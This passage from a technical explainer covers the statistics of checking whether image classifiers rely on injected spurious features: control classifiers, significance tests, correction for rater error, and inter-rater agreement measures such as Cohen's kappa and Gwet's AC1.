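| DiVE, "not smiling" | 7% | 36% |

The unbiased classifier's accuracy hardly differed between men and women, so it probably didn't rely much on gender. Yet gender changed in 7% to 15% of its pictures. Some of those changes may be errors by the checking network, but human raters make errors too, and a baseline should include such errors.

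The 12% figure for the biased classifier under Progressive Exaggeration is lower than either figure for the *unbiased* classifier under xGEM+. A control rate is therefore valid only for the generator and settings that produced it, and a rate taken from the literature can't replace it. Still, rates of 7% to 15% for an unbiased classifier make it hard to be confident that the 9% for the pens shows a fault.

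### Three baselines

The simplest baseline needs no second classifier. The tester compares how often the sky changed in the expected direction with how often it changed in the opposite direction. If the sky varies at random from picture to picture, the two counts should be about equal.

They may also differ for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The generator may tend to add clouds to castles, as above. The starting pictures can also cause a difference. The tester normally starts from palaces that the faulty classifier labels correctly, and these mostly have clear skies. A clear sky can't get any clearer, so even random changes will mostly add cloud.

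Joshi and colleagues' results show how misleading this baseline can be. They also tested an ordinary classifier trained on all the faces with black or blond hair. When they pushed black-haired faces towards "blond", 45% of the men's faces changed gender, compared with 1.6% of the women's. By this baseline, the ordinary classifier looks almost as biased as the one they biased on purpose.

A control classifier deals with both problems if the tester uses the same starting pictures, generator and settings for both classifiers and shuffles their image pairs together. The generator's associations, the room for change in the starting skies and the rater's false alarms should then affect both classifiers similarly, so if the faulty classifier gets more flags, there should be another explanation.

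The control should differ from the faulty classifier as little as possible. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) made a biased version of a smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of a separate classifier for arched eyebrows, with no retraining or other changes. For each version, they altered a face to lower the smile score and divided the change in the eyebrow score by the change in the smile score. The result was 0.01 for the original classifier and 0.97 for the biased one, which is a clear contrast, though from a single example.

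Dunn and colleagues injected their faults by further training, which might make a classifier easier to sway in general. A fair control for the castles would receive the same amount of further training on the same photographs, with the correct labels and an equal mix of clear and cloudy skies for each building. An off-the-shelf classifier is a weaker control, and it may already have learned to use the sky. Joshi and colleagues' ordinary classifier has this weakness. The collection contains few blond men, so the ordinary classifier could well have learned to use gender too. Overall, gender changed in 17% of its pictures, compared with 43% for the biased classifier. If the ordinary classifier did learn to use gender, this difference understates what the method can detect.

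The third baseline is a classifier trained on the reversed rule, "palace" if the sky is cloudy and "castle" if it is clear. It is trained just as oddly as the original faulty classifier, but a push towards "castle" should now clear the sky. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the sky becomes cloudier in 60 of 100 pushes towards "castle" under the original rule and clearer in 45 of 100 under the reversed one. A generator that draws castles under clouds regardless of the classifier would have added clouds in both cases.

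The two classifiers need different starting pictures, which complicates the comparison. The reversed classifier labels palaces correctly only if they have cloudy skies, and those skies have more room to clear. The tester can run the control on both sets of starting pictures to find out how much this matters.

| Baseline | What it rules out | What could still explain the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Movement against the expected direction | Random variation in the sky | The generator's associations; starting skies that could move only one way |
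| Control classifier | The generator's associations, the starting skies and the rater's false alarms | Effects of further training, if the control did not have it; a stand-in for clouds, such as brightness |
| Reversed rule | A generator that adds clouds to every castle; general effects of further training | Different starting skies; a stand-in for clouds |

If the budget allows only one extra classifier, it should be the control. A reversed classifier is most useful when the injected rule matches a natural association, as it may with castles and clouds, because the generator's tendency and the fault then change the sky in the same way.

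### Testing the difference

All the counts in this part are invented. Suppose the sky gets cloudier in 25 of 100 pushes towards "castle", gets clearer in 5 and shows no noticeable change in 70. The sign test leaves out the 70 and calculates the probability that 30 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 5, in either direction. That probability is about 0.0003, or once in 3,000 experiments. Random variation is therefore a very poor explanation for the imbalance, but the test doesn't show whether the classifier or the generator's associations caused it.

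Now suppose the rater flags 9 of 100 pairs from the faulty classifier and 5 of 100 from the control. Fisher's exact test takes the 14 flags as given and asks how often they would split at least this unevenly if they fell on the 200 pairs at random. That would happen about 41% of the time, so the two classifiers can't be told apart. The difference of 4 percentage points has an approximate 95% interval of

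0.04 ± 1.96·√(0.09 × 0.91/100 + 0.05 × 0.95/100),

which runs from −3 to +11 points. The fault might have no effect on the flags, or it might produce a flag in one pair in nine.

A count of 9 flags would differ significantly from the control at the usual 5% level only if the control produced no more than one. A rate of 67% would differ significantly even from a control with 40 flags.

If both classifiers started from the same 100 palaces, a sign test on only the palaces where the two results differ is more suitable. If the rater flagged 3 palaces for both classifiers, 6 for the faulty one alone and 2 for the control alone, the test compares 6 with 2 and gives a p-value of 0.29, which is still far from convincing.

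The tester should work out how many pairs are needed before generating any. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level, each classifier needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Distinguishing a flag rate of 30% from one of 10% takes about 60 pairs per classifier, but distinguishing 9% from 5% takes about 630. A test like Dunn and colleagues', with 100 pairs in each direction, is large enough to detect the faults that show up clearly but much too small for the pens.

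### Correcting for the rater's errors

A rater misses some real changes and flags some skies that didn't change. If the tester has mixed in pairs with known answers, they can use the rater's hit and false-alarm rates on those pairs to estimate how often the sky really changed. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to measure how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it in 1978, but most epidemiological studies still ignore measurement error, according to Edwards and colleagues.

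In their vocabulary, sensitivity is the hit rate (not the d′ of signal detection theory), and specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. Let π be the true share of pairs in which the sky changed as expected. Flags come from changed pairs that the rater caught and from unchanged pairs that the rater flagged by mistake, so

observed = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

Collecting the terms with π gives

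observed = π × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and therefore

π = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

A hypothetical rater with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 would flag 10% of pairs even if no sky had changed. If this rater flags 21% of pairs, the corrected rate is (0.21 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70, or about 16%. If the rater flags 9%, the corrected rate is about −1%. A negative share is impossible, but it shows that the observed rate is no higher than false alarms alone would produce.

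The correction can also raise a rate. For the same rater, 67% becomes 81%, because there were many real changes and the rater missed a fifth of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to AI models that grade other models' answers. It shows that raw rates are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. The raw and true rates are equal at (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 33% for this rater.

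The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the rater distinguishes changed pairs from unchanged ones. It is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who flags both kinds equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected rate becomes unstable when the denominator is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies chance fluctuations.

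The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks, because the tester has only estimated the rater's error rates. Edwards and colleagues give the variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/r] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where p is the observed rate among n pairs, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m and r are the numbers of known changed and unchanged pairs. With 100 ordinary pairs and 40 known pairs of each kind, the corrected 16% has a 95% interval from about 0% to 32%. If the tester somehow knew the rater's error rates exactly, it would run from 4% to 27%.

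Most of the extra width comes from the specificity. When the flag rate is low, nearly all pairs are unchanged, so a small error in the false-alarm rate affects nearly all of them. In that case, the tester should include more unchanged pairs than changed ones. With 160 unchanged pairs instead of 40, the interval would shrink to about 3% to 29%. Lee and colleagues automate this choice by starting with around ten known cases of each kind and using the results to decide which kind to add.

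A corrected rate can be imprecise or even negative when there are too few known cases. In Edwards and colleagues' HIV survey, 12 of 225 women (5.3%) tested positive. The corrected rate was 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had three known negatives for one set of films, and three of its four corrected rates for that set were below zero.

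These examples all use a normal approximation, which is rough at these sample sizes. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval is known to perform poorly. Lee and colleagues use a version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count and works better with small samples.

If the changes in the known pairs are easier to see than those in the real pairs, the corrected rate will be too low. If the error rates differ between adding and removing clouds, or between the faulty classifier's pairs and the control's, each group needs its own correction. The error rates must also describe the same kind of judgement as the flag rate, so the hit rate of one rater should not be used to correct a majority vote of three. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automatic checks on AI customer-service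 agents, corrected figures for single turns of a conversation using a sensitivity measured on patterns of failure, and so treats the results as rough orders of magnitude.

In one batch from the same study, the automatic check flagged nothing, although people had confirmed 23 defects. If a rater never flags any changes, no correction can recover the ones that were missed.

The tester still needs a control after correcting the rates, because the correction removes only the rater's errors. If the generator did add clouds, the rater was right to flag them, even if the classifier doesn't rely on clouds. When the rater's error rates are the same for both classifiers, the correction divides the difference between their flag rates by 0.70. Rates of 21% and 9% are 12 points apart before correction and 17 points apart after it, provided that the tester subtracts before rounding the lower corrected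 rate, which is negative, up to zero. The uncertainty in the difference grows by at least the same factor, so the correction can't make a doubtful difference convincing.

### Several ratings of one pair

If three people each rate the same 100 pairs, the tester has 300 ratings but only 100 pairs. With a rate of 67%, treating the ratings as 300 independent observations would give an interval from about 61% to 72%. If the three raters always agreed, the second and third would add no information, and the correct interval would still be 57% to 75%.

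The simplest remedy is a bootstrap that resamples pairs. A computer draws 100 pairs at random from the study's 100, allowing repeats, and takes all three ratings for each. It calculates the flag rate, repeats the draw and calculation 10,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this approach on comparisons between reviews of 82 scientific papers, drawing whole papers instead of single comparisons. For each repetition, it also redrew the sensitivity and specificity so that the interval for the corrected rate included the uncertainty in both.

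If several altered pictures come from the same starting palace, the computer should sample starting palaces rather than individual altered pictures, because a starting picture with a large, open sky will tend to produce a flag in each of its altered versions.

### Features chosen after looking

These tests assume that the tester chose the feature before seeing the pairs. That is automatic with an injected fault, but with an ordinary classifier a tester may notice that the lawns seem greener and then test the lawns on the same pairs. Checking 20 unrelated features at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false discovery.

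The remedy is to confirm the feature on fresh pairs. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for text classifiers. It proposes patterns that might act as shortcuts, such as the word "never", and tests each one on part of the data with Fisher's exact test, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of patterns. It keeps only the patterns that pass again on unused data. For images, a tester could explore 100 pairs freely, write down one or two features and their expected directions, and then generate another 100 pairs for new raters.

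A confirmed link between a feature and a label in the data doesn't show that a classifier uses the feature, so Ravuru and Srivastava then edit the pattern out of the text and check whether the classifier's prediction changes. Of the ten patterns they tested this way, one language model relied on nine, and another trained on the same data relied on only six. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues found that big noses and being male went together in both the training labels and the face classifiers' predictions, but altering a face to change its score for one had little effect on its score for the other.

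### When to call a fault detected

Dunn and colleagues treat a rate well above zero as detecting a fault, but set no more exact threshold. Joshi and colleagues call a classifier confounded if the share of changed pictures exceeds a limit, δ, but give no value for δ. Someone who picks the limit after seeing the rates can reach either verdict.

Ravuru and Srivastava have a better rule. They count a pattern as used by the classifier only if removing it shifts the answer by more than a minimum amount, in the expected direction, and the shift is statistically significant. For the castles, a tester could decide in advance to report a fault if, in at least one direction, the flag rate exceeds the control's by 10 percentage points or more and Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.025. The stricter limit allows for testing two directions, either of which could lead to a report. The 10-point minimum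 is arbitrary, but it prevents the tester from reporting a difference too small to matter just because the experiment was very large.

If the result falls short, the classifier may still have a fault that the test failed to detect. The interval for the difference shows how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

Flag rates are not a reliable way to rank features by importance. In Dunn and colleagues' experiment, the colour of the mountains had the highest rate, at 94%, and the slope of the pens the lowest, at 9%, but these features belong to different classifiers, and the rates also depend on the generator and the rater. Even within a single classifier, a feature that strongly affects the answer may rarely change if the search finds an easier way to reach the new label.

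The smile experiment shows that flag rates can put reliance in the wrong order. From the gap between the biased classifier's accuracy on men and on women, the researchers estimated its reliance on gender at 0.75 for "smiling" and 0.67 for "not smiling". All three generation methods gave the opposite order, with gender changing in 12% to 29% of pictures pushed towards "smiling" and 33% to 36% of those pushed towards "not smiling". An accuracy gap is only a rough measure of reliance, and 0.75 and 0.67 are not far apart. Still, a tester with only the flag rates would have concluded, with some confidence, that gender mattered more for "not smiling".

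## Measuring and handling disagreement between raters

Two raters judging the same pairs will disagree about some of them. The tester has to decide whether a disputed pair counts as flagged, and whether the raters agree well enough for the flag rate to be informative.

Suppose raters A and B each judge the same 100 pairs from the castle-and-palace test and the same 100 from a test of the classifier that tells screwdrivers from pens by their slope. The counts below are invented. Raw agreement is the share of pairs for which the raters gave the same answer.

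| | Sky | Pens |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 45 | 5 |
| Only A flags | 5 | 5 |
| Only B flags | 5 | 5 |
| Neither flags | 45 | 85 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The 90% agreement is less impressive for the pens than for the sky. If two people each flagged 10 of the 100 pen pairs at random, they would agree on 82 pairs on average, with both flagging 1 and neither flagging 81. For the sky, where each rater flags half of the pairs, they would agree on only 50 by chance.

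Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. If A flags a share p_A of the pairs and B a share p_B, the agreement expected by chance is

p_e = p_A·p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B).

With a raw agreement of p_o, kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e).

This gives (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.80 for the sky and (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.44 for the pens. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree about every pair, 0 when they agree as often as they would by flagging blindly, and negative when they agree less often than that.

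In *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of his handbook, the statistician Kilem Gwet objects that p_e is a probability of agreement only if the raters' answers are independent. They won't be if both raters look at the same pictures. This is a fair objection to calling p_e "chance" agreement, but blind flagging is still a useful benchmark.

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that Landis and Koch admitted their cut-offs were arbitrary. Kappa is also imprecise in a small test. With 100 pairs, the approximate 95% interval for the pens runs from 0.16 to 0.73, or from "slight" to "substantial".

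### Why kappa falls when flags are rare

The raters disagree about ten pairs in each test. For the sky, that is few compared with the 45 pairs they both flagged. For the pens, it is twice the 5 pairs they both flagged, so each rater confirmed only half of the other's flags. Raw agreement hides this because most of it comes from the 85 pairs that neither rater flagged.

But kappa can also fall even if the raters get no worse. For example, two raters might each have a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and make their mistakes independently. If the feature really changed in half of the pairs, they agree on about 75% of all pairs and kappa is 0.49. If it changed in only 5%, they agree on about 81%, but kappa is 0.20.

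The low kappa is still a useful warning that any one flag is much weaker evidence than before, even though the raters see as well as they did. When only 5% of the pairs changed, each rater flags 13.5% of all pairs, and about 70% of those flags are false alarms. A lower kappa on the control classifier's pairs therefore doesn't show that the raters took less care over them. The tester hopes for fewer flags on the control, and kappa tends to fall when there are fewer flags.

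Kappa can look absurd in extreme cases. *Translation, contextual adaptation, and preliminary evaluation of INCRESE-Norwegian Young* tests a form for describing personal stories of recovery. Raters who filled in the form twice gave the same answer about visual difficulties 98.8% of the time, yet kappa was 0.00. If neither rater flags anything, kappa is undefined because its formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, and this can easily happen with a good control.

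### Positive agreement and Gwet's coefficient

de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, argue for reporting agreement about positive and negative answers separately. Positive agreement is

2 × both ÷ (2 × both + only A + only B).

Positive agreement is 90% for the sky and 50% for the pens. Negative agreement, which is calculated the same way but counts items neither rater flagged instead of items both flagged, is 90% for the sky and 94% for the pens. These figures are easier to interpret than kappa because, when the raters flag equally often, positive agreement is the chance that an item flagged by one rater was also flagged by the other.

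Positive agreement doesn't correct for chance. Two raters who flag pairs at random will have a positive agreement of about 50% if each flags half of the pairs, and about 10% if each flags a tenth. When both raters flag the same share p, subtracting this baseline and rescaling gives (positive agreement − p) ÷ (1 − p), which equals kappa. For the pens, (0.50 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90 is 0.44 again.

Gwet proposed a different correction, known as AC1. It has the same form as kappa but replaces p_e with

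γ = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the average of the two raters' flag rates. The reasoning is that raters guess only on some of the pairs, and that a lopsided set of answers suggests little guessing. AC1 is 0.80 for the sky, the same as kappa, but 0.88 for the pens.

AC1 has become popular with researchers who study rare events. *The effects of delayed auditory feedback*, an experiment on speech errors, used it because the researchers expected error rates to differ between conditions, much as flag rates should differ between a faulty classifier and its control. But AC1 also depends on the flag rate, in the opposite direction. For the two raters with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, AC1 is 0.50 when half of the pairs changed and 0.76 when 5% did.

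Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that γ is really the probability that two independent raters *disagree*. They illustrate the consequences with two raters who agree as little as their rates of positive answers allow. For the pens, this would mean that each rater flagged 10 pairs, with none in common. Raw agreement would still be 80%, AC1 would be 0.76 and kappa would be −0.11. AC1 is of little use for a rare fault if it can be this high when the raters share no flags. Vach and Gerke also warn against applying Landis and Koch's verbal labels to AC1. With those labels, switching from kappa to AC1 could change the description of agreement on the pens from "moderate" to "almost perfect".

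The best evidence on the other side comes from *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022). More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, and the researchers resampled their answers into 384 sessions of 100 items with two raters each. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could count how often both raters made the same mistake. They assumed that guessing produces as many shared right answers as shared wrong ones, so they subtracted twice the rate of shared mistakes from raw agreement to get "true" reliability. In sessions with a 99-to-1 split between answers, true reliability averaged 0.56, AC1 0.62 and kappa 0.04. Across all sessions, raw agreement predicted true reliability best, accounting for 84% of its variance, compared with 72% for AC1 and 31% for kappa.

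This is a serious result, but their standard favours raw agreement because it defines true reliability as raw agreement minus a correction that averaged 13 points. When 99 of 100 items have the same right answer, two raters can do well by that standard without showing that they can recognise the exception. This matters for a rarely flagged fault, because the exceptions are what the tester wants the raters to find.

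For flags, it is most informative to report positive agreement and kappa together with the four counts for each classifier. Readers who prefer AC1 can then calculate it from the counts, for example with irrCAC, a free R package that computes most of these coefficients from a single table.

### More raters, missing answers and grades

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both answer yes or no for every image pair. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more ratings per pair, and the ratings need not come from the same people each time, so it suits crowdsourced work. Suppose three raters judge 100 pairs and flag a pair by answering yes. All three flag 4 pairs, two flag another 3, one flags another 6, and nobody flags the other 87. All three raters agree on 91 pairs, and on each of the 9 split pairs one of the three possible pairings of raters agrees, so average agreement is 94%. The raters gave 24 flags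 in 300 judgements, or 8%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.08² + 0.92² = 0.853. Fleiss' kappa is (0.94 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853), or 0.59.

A single agreement figure for several raters can hide one who disagrees with all the others. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes, gives an example in which kappa is 0.37 for observers A and B but 0.00 for A and C. *Pitfalls in the use of kappa when interpreting agreement between multiple raters* (2014) found that a pooled kappa was close to the average over pairs of raters but could mask extreme values for individual pairs, so it helps to calculate kappa for each pair of raters too. Gwet, in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, says that researchers routinely misuse the standard variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, which is not valid for confidence intervals. Resampling whole image pairs, as for the flag rate,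 avoids that formula.

Krippendorff's alpha is the better choice when some answers are missing or the raters used grades. It is

α = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the answers among the pairs. For the pens, D_o is 0.10 and D_e is 0.181, so alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. With grades, the tester can count "slightly cloudier" against "clearly cloudier" as a smaller disagreement than "slightly cloudier" against "no cloudier". Kappa for yes-or-no flags can't make this distinction.

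When raters answer the open question "What differs?", ordinary kappa can't be calculated because nobody can count all the differences that neither rater mentioned. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* (Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues) derives a kappa for such lists by assuming that the number of possible findings is very large. As that number grows, kappa approaches positive agreement, which is twice the number of shared findings divided by the combined length of the two lists. If one rater lists 60 differences, another lists 50 and 33 are on both lists, positive agreement is 66 ÷ 110, or 0.60.

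### Turning several answers into one flag

The flag rate for the pens depends on how the tester treats the ten disputed pairs. It is 5% if both raters must flag a pair, 10% if one chosen rater decides and 15% if either rater's flag is enough. For the sky, the same rules give 45%, 50% and 55%. The choice of rule can triple the rate for the pens, so leaving it unstated matters there, though it hardly matters for the sky.

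Each rule has its own error rates. The table shows results for raters with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 who make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flag rate if 5% of pairs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater decides | 0.80 | 0.10 | 13.5% |
| Both of two must flag | 0.64 | 0.01 | 4% |
| Either of two is enough | 0.96 | 0.19 | 23% |
| At least two of three must flag | 0.90 | 0.03 | 7% |

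A majority vote of three improves on a single rater in both respects. A third rater can change the result only where the first two disagree, so three full sets of ratings aren't needed. For the pens, ten extra judgements are enough. The third rater should also see some undisputed pairs, without knowing which are which, because people may judge differently if they know that every pair is difficult. The gain will be smaller in practice than in the table, since raters tend to make mistakes on the same pairs.

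Discussion can correct a slip, such as overlooking a strip of sky behind a tower, but it can also lead the less confident rater to defer to the more confident one. If the raters discuss disputed pairs, the tester should save their original answers and calculate agreement from those, because raters who talk until they agree will always have a kappa of 1.

A majority vote gives every rater equal weight. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, instead estimates each rater's reliability from the answers alone. It starts with a provisional answer for each pair, such as the majority vote, and calculates each rater's hit and false-alarm rates as if those answers were true. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each pair really changed, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

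For example, suppose that 20% of pairs changed. One rater has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and two weaker raters have rates of 0.6 and 0.3. If only the good rater flags a pair, the probability of a real change is

0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7),

or about 60%, although the majority voted against it.

The model needs at least three raters, because two raters' answers give only three independent numbers, which can't determine the five unknowns (two hit rates, two false-alarm rates and the share of changed pairs). The model also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, and its estimates are unstable when there are few flags. If a tester already has pairs with known answers, it is usually better to measure the raters' error rates directly.

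### How studies of spurious features combined their raters

Published work on irrelevant image features uses several of these rules but provides little information about agreement.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for features that an image classifier associates with a class but that are not part of the object, such as fingers for "band aid". They showed workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site five pictures that strongly activated one of the network's internal features, with the relevant area highlighted. Five workers judged whether each feature was part of the main object, and a majority vote classified 160 of the 1,160 features as spurious. In a second study, five workers per feature checked whether the highlighting stayed on the same thing across more pictures, and a majority said it did for 152 of the 160.

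A three-to-two vote counts as much towards that 95% as a unanimous one, so the figure doesn't measure how often workers agree. In a three-to-two split, only four of the ten pairs of workers agree. Singla and Feizi published the individual answers, so others can calculate the agreement. Their reported workload is puzzling, because 205 workers completing an average of 5.66 tasks each would make about 1,160 judgements, or one per feature. Five per feature would take 5,800.

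In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), a machine-learning researcher spent about 13 hours inspecting ten features for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and marked 337 features as spurious. A second labeller checked only those and removed 15, leaving 322.

The second labeller confirmed 96% of the marks, but nobody checked the other 9,663 features. If a second look at those had added no marks, positive agreement would be 98%. If it had added 337, positive agreement would be 65%, while raw agreement would still be above 96%. Checking only the marked features reduces false alarms but not misses. That suits a project that aims to compile a reliable list of spurious features, but a tester who wants to know how often the sky changed needs both raters to judge every pair.

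*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* used 182 surveys with two people each, for a total of 364 human evaluations. Each survey included an obvious picture as an attention check. The researchers counted an image as valid or invalid only if both people agreed, and say they excluded disagreements from the analysis. They don't say how many disagreements there were, and the percentages suggest that disputed images stayed in the denominator. For one generator of handwritten digits, the reported 45.45% of valid images is 20 out of all 44 images that fooled the classifier. If raters disagreed about 10 of the 44, excluding those from the denominator too would give 20 out of 34, or 59%.

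A fourth approach is to average the raters' observations, as the two dermatologists in the skin-cancer study did. For the pens, averaging gives 10% and avoids turning a disputed pair into a firm yes or no.

### Finding out why raters disagree

Bogduk (2022) points out in *On Reliability* that finding poor agreement does not explain why raters disagree. The tester can learn more by recording the size of each change and by showing each rater about twenty pairs again, well after the first viewing.

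| Cause | Where the disagreements fall | Does a rater repeat their own answer? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different criteria | Nearly all in one direction | Usually | Collect grades and apply one cut-off |
| Ambiguous feature | On one kind of picture, such as hazy skies | Usually | Write a rule for that kind and have everyone rate those pairs again |
| Unclear instruction | On pairs of every kind | Usually | Reword the instruction and start again |
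| Carelessness | Scattered, even over obvious pairs | Often not | Replace the rater under a rule fixed in advance |
| Changes near the limit of sight | On the smallest changes | Often not | Show the pictures larger or alternating, or add raters |

If A flags 20 pen pairs and B flags 10 of those same 20 and no others, raw agreement is still 90%. But A is now the one who flagged the pair in all ten disagreements. If each rater were equally likely to be the one who flagged, a split this one-sided would happen about once in 500 tests. B probably has a stricter criterion, so asking B to concentrate would not help.

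A misunderstood instruction can push kappa below zero, for instance when one rater flags skies that cleared and the other flags skies that clouded over. A flawed instruction can also produce no disagreement at all, if raters all follow it to the same wrong answer. Singla and Feizi first told their workers that a feature was spurious if removing it would not change what the object was. Workers sensibly followed this definition and marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog without limbs is still recognisably a dog. Singla and Feizi then changed the definition to features that are not part of the object. A small trial in which raters write down their reasons will usually expose such problems before they affect hundreds of pairs.

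Written reasons also make carelessness easier to spot. Singla and Feizi rejected short, generic explanations and admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% on at least 1,000 earlier tasks. A tester should decide on such exclusions before seeing the results, because removing the rater with the fewest flags afterward raises the flag rate, even if the stated reason is carelessness.

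Raters disagreed more about Zhao and colleagues' bars when the difference was barely visible. When the bars differed by eight pixels, raters agreed 84% of the time, and nearly all of that was true agreement by the researchers' measure. When the bars differed by one pixel, raters agreed 52% of the time, but true agreement was only 14%. Better instructions can't make a one-pixel difference easier to see, so if most disputed skies changed by a barely visible amount, the tester should say so and leave them disputed.

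### When raters agree on a mistake

High agreement doesn't show that the raters are right. Suppose the tester tells both raters that castles should have cloudier skies, and the generator darkens the whole picture whenever it is pushed towards "castle". Both raters may then mistake the darker sky for a cloudier one. They could produce the counts in the sky column, with a kappa of 0.80, even if the clouds had not changed in any of the 45 pairs they both flagged.

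Adding more raters with the same expectation makes the error look more certain. The Dawid–Skene model would make this worse by treating the shared answers as the truth and rating the one person who hadn't heard what to expect as unreliable. Neuhaus and colleagues' second labeller may have had a similar problem, since every feature on the list had already seemed spurious to someone else.

Even raters who don't share an expectation can make the same mistake. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, two raters judging bars that differed by one pixel gave the same wrong answer in about 19% of cases. The tester can detect shared errors only with an outside standard, such as pairs in which the tester darkened the building and left the clouds alone. If both raters flag many of these pairs, their kappa doesn't matter. The tester can also tell only some of the raters which direction to expect, then compare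 the two groups' flag rates.

### Why a large difference can survive disagreement

Disagreement between raters adds noise to each flag, but a comparison with a control may still be clear. In this invented example, rater A flags much more readily than rater B.

| | Faulty classifier | Control classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 50 | 5 |
| Only A flags | 20 | 15 |
| Only B flags | 5 | 3 |
| Neither flags | 25 | 77 |
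| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Although these kappas would worry many reviewers, the tester doesn't have to settle who is right about the disputed pairs, because the difference between the two classifiers is similar however the ratings are counted. A flags 70 of the faulty classifier's pairs and 20 of the control's, while B flags 55 and 8. If both must flag a pair, the counts are 50 and 5, and if either is enough, they are 75 and 23. The difference is between 45 and 52 percentage points in all four cases.

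This works because the raters make the same kinds of mistake on both sets of pairs. If a rater answers a fifth of all pairs at random, the expected difference between the classifiers shrinks by a fifth, but no expected difference appears where there was none. That holds only if the rater doesn't know which classifier a pair came from.

The pen comparison has no such margin. Suppose that both raters flag 2 of the control's pairs, A alone flags 3 and B alone flags 3. The faulty classifier then has 5 flags to the control's 2 if both raters must agree, 10 to 5 if only one rater's flags are used, and 15 to 8 if a flag from either rater is enough. With 100 pairs per classifier, none of these differences is statistically significant. Resolving the disputed pairs could make the difference significant, for example by leaving 12 flags against 3, but only if the decisions went heavily against the faulty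 classifier. Otherwise the tester needs more pairs, or a generator that can turn a pen around.

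## How often people find an injected feature

Dunn and colleagues knew what they had planted in each classifier, so they knew where to look in every pair. Their flag rates measure how often the sky visibly changed, but not how many people would have noticed the sky unprompted. Other researchers have come closer to measuring that by giving people images from a classifier with a known reliance and counting how many found it. Most of these experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used generators worse than today's, so people might do better with newer images.

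### Counterfactuals against a grid of ordinary pictures

Sixt and colleagues ran the most careful comparison, using their drawings of two kinds of cartoon animal. They recruited 240 people online and randomly assigned each to one of three displays. Each row of the counterfactual display showed one animal changing gradually as the generator moved the classifier's score from one kind towards the other. The second display was a grid of 50 ordinary drawings in five columns, sorted by how certain the classifier was. The third showed "concepts", rows of drawings with highlights on the regions that activate some part of the network.

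Everyone then judged whether each of five named attributes was relevant to the classifier. The participants were not experts, but they had academic degrees, watched three tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The researchers dropped 48 people whose written reasons showed a serious misunderstanding or looked copied and pasted, which left 192.

| Attribute | Does the classifier rely on it? | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with the grid | Correct with concepts |
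|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 100% | 86% | 46% |
| Colour | Yes | 82% | 59% | 32% |
| Block shape | Yes | 90% | 93% | 32% |
| Background | No | 79% | 96% | 19% |
| Posture | No | 71% | 70% | 32% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

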